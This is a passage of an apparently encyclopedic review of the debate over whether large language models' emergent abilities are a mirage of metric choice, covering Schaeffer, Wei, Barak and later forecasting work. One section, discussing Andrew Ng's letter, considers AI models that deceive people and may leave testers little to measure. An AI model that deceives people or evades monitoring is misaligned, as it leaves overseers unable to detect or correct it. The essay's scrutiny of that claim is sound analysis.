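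In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as addition, multiplication and reversing a list. Accuracy did not fall with length as it would under the independence formula, which assumes that every token has the same independent chance of error. Raju and Netrapalli argue that the errors are correlated, and propose that small errors build up across the text until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their formula fits most of the data well, though it failed completely for one model's ordinary addition.

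Raju and Netrapalli studied models that write out reasoning before they answer, and varied the length of the task rather than the size of the model. Even so, their result undermines p^L as a description of errors but supports the mirage argument's broader idea that gradual underlying changes can cause a steep change in the score.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error, while the rest become nearly certain as the context builds up. They would therefore replace the single error rate with two. They built their model from other people's findings and have not fitted it to a common dataset, so it deserves less weight. It also concerns long outputs more than five-digit sums.

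A more serious difficulty remains even if errors are independent. Substituting the power law into the accuracy formula gives:

accuracy ≈ exp(−L(N / c)^α)

Making the answer L times as long multiplies its total loss by L, which a larger model can offset. With α = −0.5 and L = 5, the model needs 25 times as many parameters. On a logarithmic axis, the curve for five tokens is therefore the curve for one token shifted to the right, and is no steeper. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same kind of delay for any test that requires several correct fields at once.

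Edit distance is the one-token curve turned upside down and stretched. In the idealized model it also has a steep section, but at language model sizes 25 times smaller than for exact match. It looks gentle beside exact match because, over the sizes that researchers test, the two metrics show different parts of the same curve. The early part of that curve is less steep on real tasks, since even a guessed digit is right about one time in ten.

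Miranda makes a related point in the AIhub interview, saying that the model produces jumps even for a single token because accuracy is an exponential function of the loss. Requiring more tokens moves the jump to larger models. How steep the jump is on a logarithmic axis depends on how fast the loss for this particular task falls (α).

Kaplan and colleagues' value of α for general text, −0.076, is much too small to explain GPT-3's jump in accuracy on three-digit addition. With that value, accuracy could never rise by more than about 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but GPT-3's rose by 72 points over a thirteenfold increase. The loss on sums must therefore have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary text, and the metric does not explain why.

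Brown and colleagues' published scores allow a rough check. The negative logarithm of accuracy estimates the total loss on the answer, and L cancels when one compares two models. This quantity falls from 6.5 to 4.7 between GPT-3's smallest version and the 6.7-billion-parameter version, a 54-fold increase in size, and from 4.7 to 0.22 over the next 26-fold increase. The corresponding values of α are about −0.08 and −0.94. A single power law can't describe both declines, even though taking the logarithm has already removed the distortion that exact match introduces.

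The check has weaknesses. The smallest model's score rests on three correct answers out of 2,000, some of the small models' successes were probably guesses, and the average again mixes easy and hard sums. Even so, the rate at which GPT-3's addition improved seems to have changed between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and his co-authors can accept this, because they require only that the loss fall smoothly and predictably, and they use the power law as an illustration. But allowing the loss curve to bend more leaves less of the jump for the metric to explain.

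### Smooth curves and forecasts

The mirage argument treats sharpness and unpredictability together, but it explains sharpness much better. Exact-match accuracy is a known function of per-token accuracy. If a forecaster can tell from small models that a large one will have a per-token accuracy of 0.9, they can calculate that its exact-match accuracy on five-token answers will be 0.59. The metric misleads only forecasters who extend the flat line of past scores, a method that Wei and colleagues had shown to fail.

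Converting per-token probability to accuracy also magnifies forecasting errors. If a forecast per-token probability of 0.9 could be off by 0.02 in either direction, accuracy on a five-token answer could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.66. On answers of 100 tokens, raising the per-token probability from 0.98 to 0.99 raises accuracy from 13 percent to 37 percent. Multiple choice is even harder to forecast, because the forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

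Schaeffer and his co-authors confirmed predictions about how curves for existing models would look after rescoring. They did not fit a trend to the three smaller models, use it to forecast the 175-billion-parameter model's score, and check the result. When they call a curve "predictable", they mean that it looks regular once all the points are on it. Schaeffer later took part in work on why real forecasts are so difficult.

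Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of possible hindsight bias, since researchers may find a metric that improves smoothly only after they have seen the jump. It adds that people often care about the score that jumps, and it is unclear whether the smooth metric predicts it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise accepts that smooth measures suggest an underlying regularity, but says researchers must identify the right measure beforehand. It also warns that a measure can be easy to predict and still fail to track the ability in question.

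Arithmetic suits this argument unusually well because the answer to a sum consists of digits, and anyone can count the wrong ones. In the Stanford slides *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group questions whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of the probability per token. If the ability is writing a working program, counting wrong tokens may reveal little about how close a failed attempt came.

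### Does a steep score mean a missing ability?

The formula p^L also describes tasks with several steps, where p is the chance of getting one step right. *Foundational Challenges* discusses research in which a capability depends on several simpler skills, each of which improves smoothly. Performance on the combined task looks emergent because the success rates for the individual skills multiply. The mirage argument uses the same mathematics for tokens instead of skills, but a model that cannot combine the steps really can't do the task.

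*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) favours the sceptical reading of such a case. Nineteen models took a test of multi-step reasoning in Korean, and scores stayed near zero until training compute passed a certain level, then rose sharply. The last step in one part of the test was a simple division, which few people would count as an emergent ability. The paper examines accuracy at each step and attributes the jump to errors that accumulate across the steps.

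The argument convincingly explains how the score came about, but whether the ability is a mirage depends on what "ability" means. The steps of a calculation are the place to look for what the models learned, while the final answer matters to someone who wants to use it. Miranda compares language models with school pupils, who get partial credit when they forget to carry a one. In reply to the paper, Wei pointed out that a user who asks for a sum wants the right number.

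*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) rejects both sides' evidence. It argues that emergence means a network has acquired a new capability, and that no performance curve can show whether this has happened, because a metric might miss the change or jump without one. The only real test, on this view, is to examine what has changed in the network's internal representations. Schaeffer and his co-authors studied only outputs, as had Wei and colleagues, so neither group's evidence meets this standard. The standard requires much more evidence than anyone had in 2023, but the paper is right that a smooth score doesn't prove the underlying mechanism is unchanged.

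### How much the paper claims

The paper makes its claim more strongly in some passages than in others. The abstract attributes emergent abilities to researchers' choice of metrics rather than to "fundamental changes" in the models, but ends by suggesting only that these abilities "may not be" a fundamental property of scaling. Elsewhere, the paper states that its three factors can fully explain sharp and unpredictable changes. The limitations section, however, says the paper should not be read as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Its stated message is that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages".

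Other researchers had proposed that performance follows a power law with one or more breaks, in which case some jumps would be real. In their section on related work, Schaeffer and his co-authors also accept that this explanation and their own could both be true, each for different abilities. They call it an interesting hypothesis that models learn language in discrete pieces and that a task becomes possible once a model has all the pieces it needs.

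They also acknowledge two limits on their evidence. They could not query several of the models behind the most prominent claims of emergence, and they knew of no study of whether human judgments of quality have thresholds. The second gap matters because they accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. If users regard an answer as useless until it is entirely correct, a harsh metric accurately reflects their preferences.

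"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" adds in its discussion that researchers who search enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps by chance. It lists at least 220 BIG-bench tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and puts the total at around a million combinations, but those numbers multiply to 88,000. The warning still holds with the smaller figure, although chance is a poor explanation for the best-known cases, such as addition, which researchers had tested on thousands of problems.

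Schaeffer put the argument more strongly in public, telling Stanford HAI in May 2023 that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The Stanford HAI article reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence, whereas the published paper has 39 metrics and finds possible emergence under at most 5. The article also concludes that nobody need worry about reaching artificial general intelligence by accident. If such a system emerges, Schaeffer said, "we should be able to see it coming". That is a claim about forecasting, but the paper's experiments had tested only the shape of the curves.

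## The first replies and the public reception, 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, within weeks of the mirage argument, Wei published a blog post answering the common objections to emergent abilities one at a time. He didn't think any of them debunked the idea, but in several of his replies he gave up part of what the 2022 paper had suggested.

### Is partial credit worth anything?

Wei accepted that performance on some tasks jumps under exact match but improves smoothly under another metric. He replied that people usually want the exact answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei saw no use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. He added that researchers build models to do well on benchmarks, so a benchmark should reward the behaviour they care about.

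In a blog post on the debate, Pradeep Niroula illustrates this arbitrariness by asking whether 381, 038 and −380 are equally good answers when the right one is 380. Edit distance ignores the size of an error, so it would treat 381 and −380 alike if each character is a token. Wei and colleagues had reasoned similarly in 2022, when they left word unscrambling out of their partial-credit check because they thought exact match was the only sensible metric for it.

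In this reply, Wei defends the importance of the jumps without disputing where they come from. His argument is compatible with the claim that models gradually get better at predicting each token, and Schaeffer and his co-authors had already accepted that the best metric may depend on what people want. The point about benchmarks also partly weakens Wei's case, because a developer whose small models all score zero can't tell from the score which of two training methods is better, while a partial-credit metric might show the difference. Schaeffer and his colleagues recommend continuous metrics "when possible" in the summary they posted on his website.

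Wei wrote that finding a smooth metric would be "very significant" if it allowed researchers to predict the score they care about. He called such a measure a surrogate metric, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. He also outlined how researchers might make a forecast: take the loss and accuracy of many small models, predict the loss of a large one, and convert that loss into an accuracy.

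Converting loss to accuracy is the difficult step, because if all the small models score near zero, their results don't show how accuracy will depend on loss once accuracy starts to rise. The forecaster has to assume a formula or learn the relation from another source. Still, Wei had named a result that would count as evidence against unpredictability, and a smooth curve alone was not enough.

### A kink in the loss

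Wei also argued that some jumps remain under a smooth measure. He returned to two of the BIG-bench tasks on which the 2022 paper had compared LaMDA's error rate with its loss. The loss was slightly smoother than the error rate on modified arithmetic, but on transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet it had a large kink that broke the earlier trend.

The kink is a bigger problem for the mirage argument than a jump in a partial-credit score would be. The argument is that the loss falls smoothly and the scoring rule makes abilities seem to jump, but this kink is in the loss itself, so exact-match scoring can't have caused it.

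But this is one task in one family of models, and LaMDA's loss on it was already falling before the kink. A gradual bend can also look sharp when only a few model sizes are plotted. The example is good evidence that metrics don't explain everything, but much weaker evidence that an ability appeared from nothing. GPT-3's addition scores are similar evidence, since they also seem to improve faster beyond a certain model size.

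### Axes and missing model sizes

Some critics blamed the logarithmic horizontal axis for the apparent jumps. Wei redrew the BIG-bench arithmetic graph with an ordinary axis and still found a spike between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. He also defended the logarithmic axis on the grounds that developers scale models by multiples. Each PaLM model is about eight times as large as the one before, and LaMDA's sizes roughly double.

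He was right that the rise doesn't vanish, but the axis affects where it looks steepest. On a logarithmic axis, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rises fastest between 13 and 175 billion parameters, at 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 26 between 6.7 and 13 billion. On a linear axis, it rises fastest between 6.7 and 13 billion, at 1.2 points per additional billion parameters, compared with 0.4 after that. A reader could reasonably draw different conclusions from the two graphs about the size at which GPT-3 learned to add.

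Another objection concerned the vertical axis. Nobody had explained why accuracy should follow anything like a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis and an ordinary vertical one. Wei responded by plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale, because an accuracy of zero has no logarithm, and reported that the curve kept its shape. This was a weak test, as the addition scores show:

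| GPT-3 parameters | Accuracy (%) | Logarithm of error rate (base 10) | Logarithm of accuracy (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | −0.001 | −2.82 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | −0.004 | −2.05 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | −0.038 | −1.08 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | −0.708 | −0.09 |

The logarithm of the error rate spreads out models that are nearly perfect and squeezes together models that nearly always fail, so it hides early progress just as accuracy does. The logarithm of accuracy shows that progress. On that scale, the improvement from the smallest model to the one with 6.7 billion parameters is almost as large as the later gains. The curve still bends upwards because the early improvement took a far larger increase in size.

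Wei conceded more on the question of missing model sizes. Critics had argued that the improvement would look continuous if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size, since adding one parameter to a million-parameter model would not raise its accuracy from 50 to 90 percent. Wei called this a reasonable point in theory. He replied that even on a smooth curve, performance stays flat up to some size and then starts to climb, and extending the flat part does not predict the climb.

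Wei also mentioned the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion that the definition of emergence should specify a threshold size. A model with one or two parameters fails at almost everything, so without a threshold nearly every ability is "not present in smaller models". Wei doubted that many people were making this objection, but the 2022 definition does have this gap.

After these concessions, Wei's case rested on a contrast in predictability and no longer required a literal discontinuity. He wrote that models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute were enough to predict its loss on some evaluations, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

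### Curves that fall before they rise

Wei thought the best examples of emergence were tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. He doubted that changing the metric or the graph would make such a U-shaped curve look smooth or predictable.

He was right about the graph. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis can't turn a decline into an improvement, because it doesn't change which of two models scores higher. A different metric can change that. Suppose a small model gives the correct option probabilities of 0.51 and 0.10 on two questions with two options each, and a larger model gives it 0.45 on both. Accuracy falls from 50 percent to zero, but the Brier score improves from 0.53 to 0.30. Wei did not report rescoring the U-shaped tasks, so his doubt about metrics was a plausible guess. The curves are clearer evidence against simple extrapolation,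 because extending a falling line gets the direction of change wrong, whereas extending a flat line only misses the improvement.

He also cited chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Compared with answering directly, this makes small models less accurate and large models much more accurate. Wei's intuition is that small models confuse themselves because they can't sustain a long chain of reasoning. The reversal matters to anyone choosing a prompt, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in accuracy, because two smooth curves can cross.

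### When one mistake ruins the task

In December 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked whether emergence was fundamental, a mirage or both, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compared a language model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases continuously with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time, then rises sharply as the typical jump approaches a metre.

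So far this supports Schaeffer and his co-authors, whose paper Barak calls beautiful. But he denies that all emergent abilities are therefore a mirage, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require several things to go right. A model that writes a long chain of thought has to solve a series of smaller problems, and one mistake can ruin the rest of its reasoning. The chance of getting every step right is the product of the chances for each step, just as the chance of an exact match in the mirage paper is the product of the chances for each token.

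Schaeffer and his co-authors attribute the harsh scoring to the tester's choice of metric, but Barak argues that some tasks require every step to be right. A tester can give partial credit for four correct digits out of five, but a proof with one false step is invalid however it is scored. Barak therefore considers the sharp rise a real change in what the model can do, even though it results from combining many small successes.

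Barak's argument about prediction is more original. Anyone with a tape measure can follow the athlete's progress and estimate when they will clear the hurdle. But researchers may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable components, especially before any model has solved it. They could then forecast a larger model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it would be able to do.

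His own research with colleagues gives a small example of how hard it can be to find the right measure. They trained networks to compute parity, which is whether a particular set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant bits changed more gradually. Someone watching only the loss, the usual smooth measure, would have missed the gradual progress.

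Barak's account assumes that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes has more than one chance at each step, so its overall success rate need not equal the product of its success rates on the individual steps. Self-correction weakens the formula, but it makes forecasting even harder, because the forecaster must also predict how well the model will correct itself.

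### Can rescaling straighten any curve?

The objections about axes lead to a more general worry. Stretching or squeezing parts of the vertical axis can make any curve that always rises look straight or bend sharply, so it is unclear what it means to say that an ability "really" improves smoothly.

Gregory Lewis develops this argument in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that measuring the size of an improvement requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but not necessarily 50 percent better. Benchmark scores can usually rank models, but the distances between scores may mean very little. Lewis's main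 example is a pair of popular graphs of AI progress, one nearly straight and the other curving steeply upwards. He argues that they are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis.

He extends the criticism to prediction loss, which he compares to reaction time in people, a measure related to intelligence but not proportional to it. The criticism also bears on the 2023 dispute, in which Schaeffer and his co-authors call edit distance a linear metric. Edit distance is roughly linear in the error rate per token, but there is no reason to treat either that error rate or exact match as the true scale of arithmetic ability, so a curve is not more accurate just because it is smooth.

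Niroula's comparison with boiling water has the same complication. He points out that the energy of heated water increases continuously, so someone who watched only the energy wouldn't notice the water boil. That is true if energy is plotted against the heat supplied, but if it is plotted against temperature, it jumps at the boiling point. Anyone can see water turn to steam without drawing either graph, but in 2023 neither side had an equally independent way to check what had changed in a language model.

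Rescaling can't straighten a U-shaped curve or separate small models that have exactly the same score. It also doesn't affect whether a forecast comes true. If someone predicts that the next model will get 80 percent of three-digit sums right and it gets 10 percent, the prediction is wrong whichever axis is used.

### An award and a simpler story

In December 2023 the mirage paper won one of two main-track Outstanding Paper awards at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference received 13,300 submissions that year and accepted 3,540, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023). The announcement reprints the paper's abstract but doesn't give the committee's reasons. The award is good evidence that experts valued the paper, but not that they accepted its broadest claims.

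By then the paper already had a public reputation. In May 2023, a Stanford HAI article contrasted it with an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders. The letter called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of unpredictable models with "emergent capabilities". The article suggested that readers could perhaps set that concern aside. Schaeffer said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but his experiments had compared ways of scoring outputs and did not test how a model's parts combine.

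The Stanford article also reports that ability grew continuously and linearly under the metrics without emergence. The BIG-bench analysis can't support this, because it looked for high breakthrough scores, and a curve can get a low score if it rises steadily, fluctuates, or barely changes.

In February 2024, the Austin ML Journal Club raised two further questions about that analysis. Its members, who otherwise found the paper compelling, couldn't tell how the researchers had chosen the cutoff for a possible emergent ability. They also noticed that accuracy showed no sign of emergence in the BIG-bench results, although the researchers elsewhere describe it as prone to produce jumps. Neither point affects the rescoring of GPT-3's arithmetic, which remains the strongest evidence but covers far fewer tasks.

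Some early coverage used more cautious wording. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* quoted the researchers' statement that earlier emergent abilities "might likely be a mirage". The published version of the paper limits this claim to some of those abilities. The Decoder also named a possible emergent ability that the researchers had not examined, learning a task from examples in the prompt, which all few-shot tests of emergence depend on.

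Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, published in February 2024, gave the paper's critics more space. Koyejo told the magazine that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with measurement as with what the models are doing. This fits the evidence better than Schaeffer's remark that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, since it attributes part of the explanation to the models. Koyejo also said that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for", but the paper had not tested this with a forecast.

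Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, she said, the abilities "are still unpredictable". Alex Tamkin of Anthropic praised the way the paper separates a multistep task into its components, but said that jumps also occur in single-step tasks and under continuous metrics, which is consistent with the kink that Wei reported. Xia Hu of Rice University conjectured that future models would draw on knowledge from other tasks and models, so a change of metric might no longer explain away their jumps.

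The mirage paper's argument reached Congress in a much simpler form. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports that the House Science Committee described the 2022 paper on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Even the boldest passages of the mirage paper don't dispute that large models can do things small ones can't, which is all that the 2022 definition literally requires. The center also found exaggeration on the other side, in a voiceover on the television programme *60 Minutes* that described AI systems as "teaching themselves skills", which was never part of any scientific definition of emergence.

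### Seeing danger in advance

In a 2024 letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng used the paper to argue against fears that AI could suddenly become dangerous. He describes how his five-year-old daughter recruited her three-year-old brother to mislead him in hide-and-seek, whispering loudly enough for Ng to hear. He expects AI's ability to deceive people to grow as gradually as a child's. This would give people ample warning and time to intervene, provided developers keep monitoring their systems and testing them for harmful behaviour.

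Ng explains the mathematics correctly, comparing exact match to a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right, but his conclusion needs two further steps that the mathematics doesn't provide. An ability that improves gradually with model size can still appear suddenly, because developers may skip the sizes in between. OpenAI's GPT-3 family went straight from 13 to 175 billion parameters, and most of the improvement at adding numbers came between those two sizes.

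People also need to measure the gradual improvement as it happens. Testers can easily count the correct digits in a sum, but nobody had an equivalent count for deception, and a model that deceives well may leave them little to count. Ng's own example shows that gradual progress can surprise most people. AlphaGo improved gradually for years, yet its victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public. Researchers who followed the field had better warning, which supports his case for monitoring.

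Schaeffer's prediction that people would see artificial general intelligence coming has the same weakness. The mirage paper makes a good case that warning signs may exist below the threshold at which a score starts to rise, but it doesn't show that anyone will know which signs to look for.

### From sharpness to forecasting

By early 2024, less disagreement remained about sharpness. Wei had granted that a curve might look continuous with enough model sizes, and Barak had accepted that smooth progress can underlie a sharp jump in scores. Schaeffer and his co-authors had never denied that exact-match scores jump. Wei, Li and Tamkin all called instead for a way to predict the next jump. Tamkin told Quanta Magazine that he hoped researchers would build "a science of prediction" so that the next generation of models would not surprise them.

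The Georgetown explainer, published in April 2024, makes prediction the central question for policymakers. It notes that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. To show how hard it would be to find such a metric in advance, the explainer describes a RAND Corporation experiment on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Groups with and without access to a model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans, and the models did not seem to help. There might be a continuous metric that could show at what scale a future model would start to help, but finding it would not be straightforward.

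For ordinary benchmarks, researchers could at least test whether large models' scores are predictable by giving a forecaster the small models' probabilities and the scoring rule, withholding the large models' results, and comparing the forecast with the actual scores.

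## Attempts to predict the jumps, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had already made a forecast of this kind. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published a month before the mirage paper, OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. It registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

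The test was HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model that samples its answers at random solves a given problem on some attempts and fails on others, so each problem has a pass rate. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of this rate followed a power law in training compute, C:

−(average log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

For a single problem, this gives a pass rate of exp(−αC^(−k)), which is the mirage paper's formula for exact-match accuracy with compute in place of parameters. The pass rate can climb steeply, but the logarithm of its negative logarithm forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and a forecaster can extend that line. An accurate forecast requires the right slope, which k determines. If a small model passes 1 percent of the time, the formula predicts that a model with a thousand times the compute will pass 31 percent of the time if k is 0.2,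 and 44 percent if k is 0.25.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The report gives no figures for the errors and doesn't describe the models, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work. People also usually quote the average pass rate rather than the average logarithm, and the two can differ. If a model passes one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, its average pass rate is 50 percent, but the average logarithm corresponds to 30 percent.

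More important for the dispute, OpenAI used only problems that every small model had solved at least once when allowed many attempts. It could therefore track a weak ability as it grew stronger, but it had no method for abilities that the small models did not show at all. OpenAI also admits that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model judges whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Smaller models had got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

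### Counting very rare successes

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the first open attempt to test whether such forecasts work. They suspected that many models that score zero succeed occasionally, but too rarely for an ordinary test to detect. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt each question until it succeeds once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000.

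PassUntil extends the mirage paper's point about test resolution by adding more attempts at the same questions, where Schaeffer and his co-authors had added more questions. It also keeps the harsh scoring rule, so researchers can forecast the score people care about without the kind of smooth surrogate that Wei had asked for.

The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted curves to the results of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest. They tried both a single curve for the task's average and a separate curve for each question, because some questions become solvable much sooner than others. For questions that the small models rarely solved, they used the loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate.

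| Task and training text | Actual success rate (%) | Forecast, one curve per task (%) | Forecast, one curve per question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding, mixed | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie, mixed | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The paper's headline error of 0.05 percent comes from the first row. On Emoji Movie, a film-guessing task that the paper singles out as a standard example of emergence, the same method overshoots by 19 percent. The largest model succeeds at this task only about once in 380 attempts, so the forecast ends well before any jump. The forecast also covers only a small increase in scale, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the researchers increased the training text in proportion, about 2.6 times the compute.

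PassUntil doesn't work for multiple choice, because a model guessing among four options soon succeeds by luck. The formula also failed on some written tasks. On five of eight BIG-bench tasks that require models to pick up unusual patterns from the prompt, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the scaling law. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". They fitted curves to these tasks but didn't claim to be able to predict them.

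Forecasts can be badly wrong when accuracy accelerates with model size, as it did for GPT-3 on three-digit addition. Extending the trend from the smallest version and the 6.7-billion-parameter version, even on OpenAI's double-logarithmic scale, gives an accuracy of about 3 percent at 175 billion parameters. The actual accuracy was 80.4 percent.

Hu and colleagues prove that requiring every step of a task to be right can't produce acceleration in their sense. If the success rate on each step follows the scaling law, the easy steps improve quickly at first, but the hardest step eventually limits progress, so the combined curve slows down relative to the law. They suggest that acceleration occurs because a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, for the same task, and one that starts out weak but improves quickly eventually becomes the dominant one. A curve based on two circuits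 fit their data better, but it also had more adjustable numbers, so the better fit is only weak evidence for the circuits.

### Pooling public models

Few model families have enough members to trace a steep curve, and training more is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead pooled 77 public models from 21 families. Some developers get much more ability than others from the same amount of training compute, so they placed the models on a common scale using scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval.

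Those scores were closely related. Using principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measures with a few combined ones, the researchers found that three combined scores captured about 97 percent of the variation among the models. One of them, which reflected a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80 percent by itself and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the combined scores to performance on the task they wanted to forecast.

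They tested this on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. By default, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and tested it on 30 larger ones. For arithmetic, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores.

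With this many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, which is good evidence for the mirage paper's suggestion that testing too few model sizes can make a gradual rise look abrupt. Results from the weaker models, some only slightly better than chance, were often sufficient to predict where the rise would come. Forecasts based on compute alone were much worse.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024. The forecasts held up when the team checked them that September against 20 newly released models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In a separate test, the team predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) using only weaker models.

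The formula requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which can be measured only after the model is trained. To make a forecast before training, a developer must also predict those scores from compute, which adds another source of error. The study is therefore stronger evidence that emergent abilities improve in step with other abilities than that anyone could have predicted them before training.

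### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

In 2024 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, the three authors of the mirage paper, joined other researchers to ask why benchmark scores were still so hard to predict. The answer that Schaeffer and colleagues give for multiple-choice tests is that the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. A question with two options is enough to show the problem:

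| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Loss on the correct option (lower is better) | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Correct option's share of the two | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Multiple choice grade | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model did, so the loss on that answer falls. But the wrong answer's probability rises even more, and the model now gets the question wrong. This could happen if a model learns what kind of answer a question calls for before it learns which answer is true. A forecaster could therefore predict the loss on the right answer perfectly and still be wrong about whether the model answers correctly.

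To find out how much this matters in practice, the researchers ran five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation for the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 on about 90 percent of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, that share fell to about 40 percent. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The same ordering of metrics appeared in most combinations of benchmark and model family.

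The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, which is some help in forecasting. However, models that gave the right option the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probabilities they gave the wrong ones. These differences do not simply cancel out over many questions, because extra probability on a wrong option changes the grade only if that option becomes more probable than the right one. A good forecast might therefore require a separate trend for every option on every question. The researchers leave open whether anyone can fit such trends reliably.

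The result separates smoothness from predictability, which the mirage paper had treated together. A score is smooth if it changes little between models of similar size. It is predictable if a larger model's score can be estimated, within a useful margin, from the scores of smaller models. The Brier score had made LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappear, but it did not restore predictability. A score can also be predictable without being smooth, since a steep exact-match curve can be calculated from per-token probabilities.

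The mirage paper's first author was now explaining an unpredictability that remained after the change of metric. This didn't contradict his account of sharpness, and he also attributed the unpredictability to the scoring, because the tester compares the options. But in doing so he largely conceded Tianshi Li's objection that the abilities were "still unpredictable", at least for multiple choice.

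An important limit of the study is that the researchers made no forecasts. A correlation shows whether scores rise with compute among existing models, but not how far off a forecast would be. Average scores may also be easier to predict than answers to individual questions. The researchers cite other work in which averages over dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than single tasks.

### Moving the threshold within reach

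In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the scale at which models begin to succeed at a task, using only models that still guess at random. They found that fine-tuning on the task let models succeed at a smaller scale, and that more training examples lowered this threshold further. They could therefore measure the threshold for several amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolate to almost none, which stands in for ordinary few-shot prompting.

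They measured scale by the loss L on general text, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. In their model, the score stays flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, then rises in a straight line:

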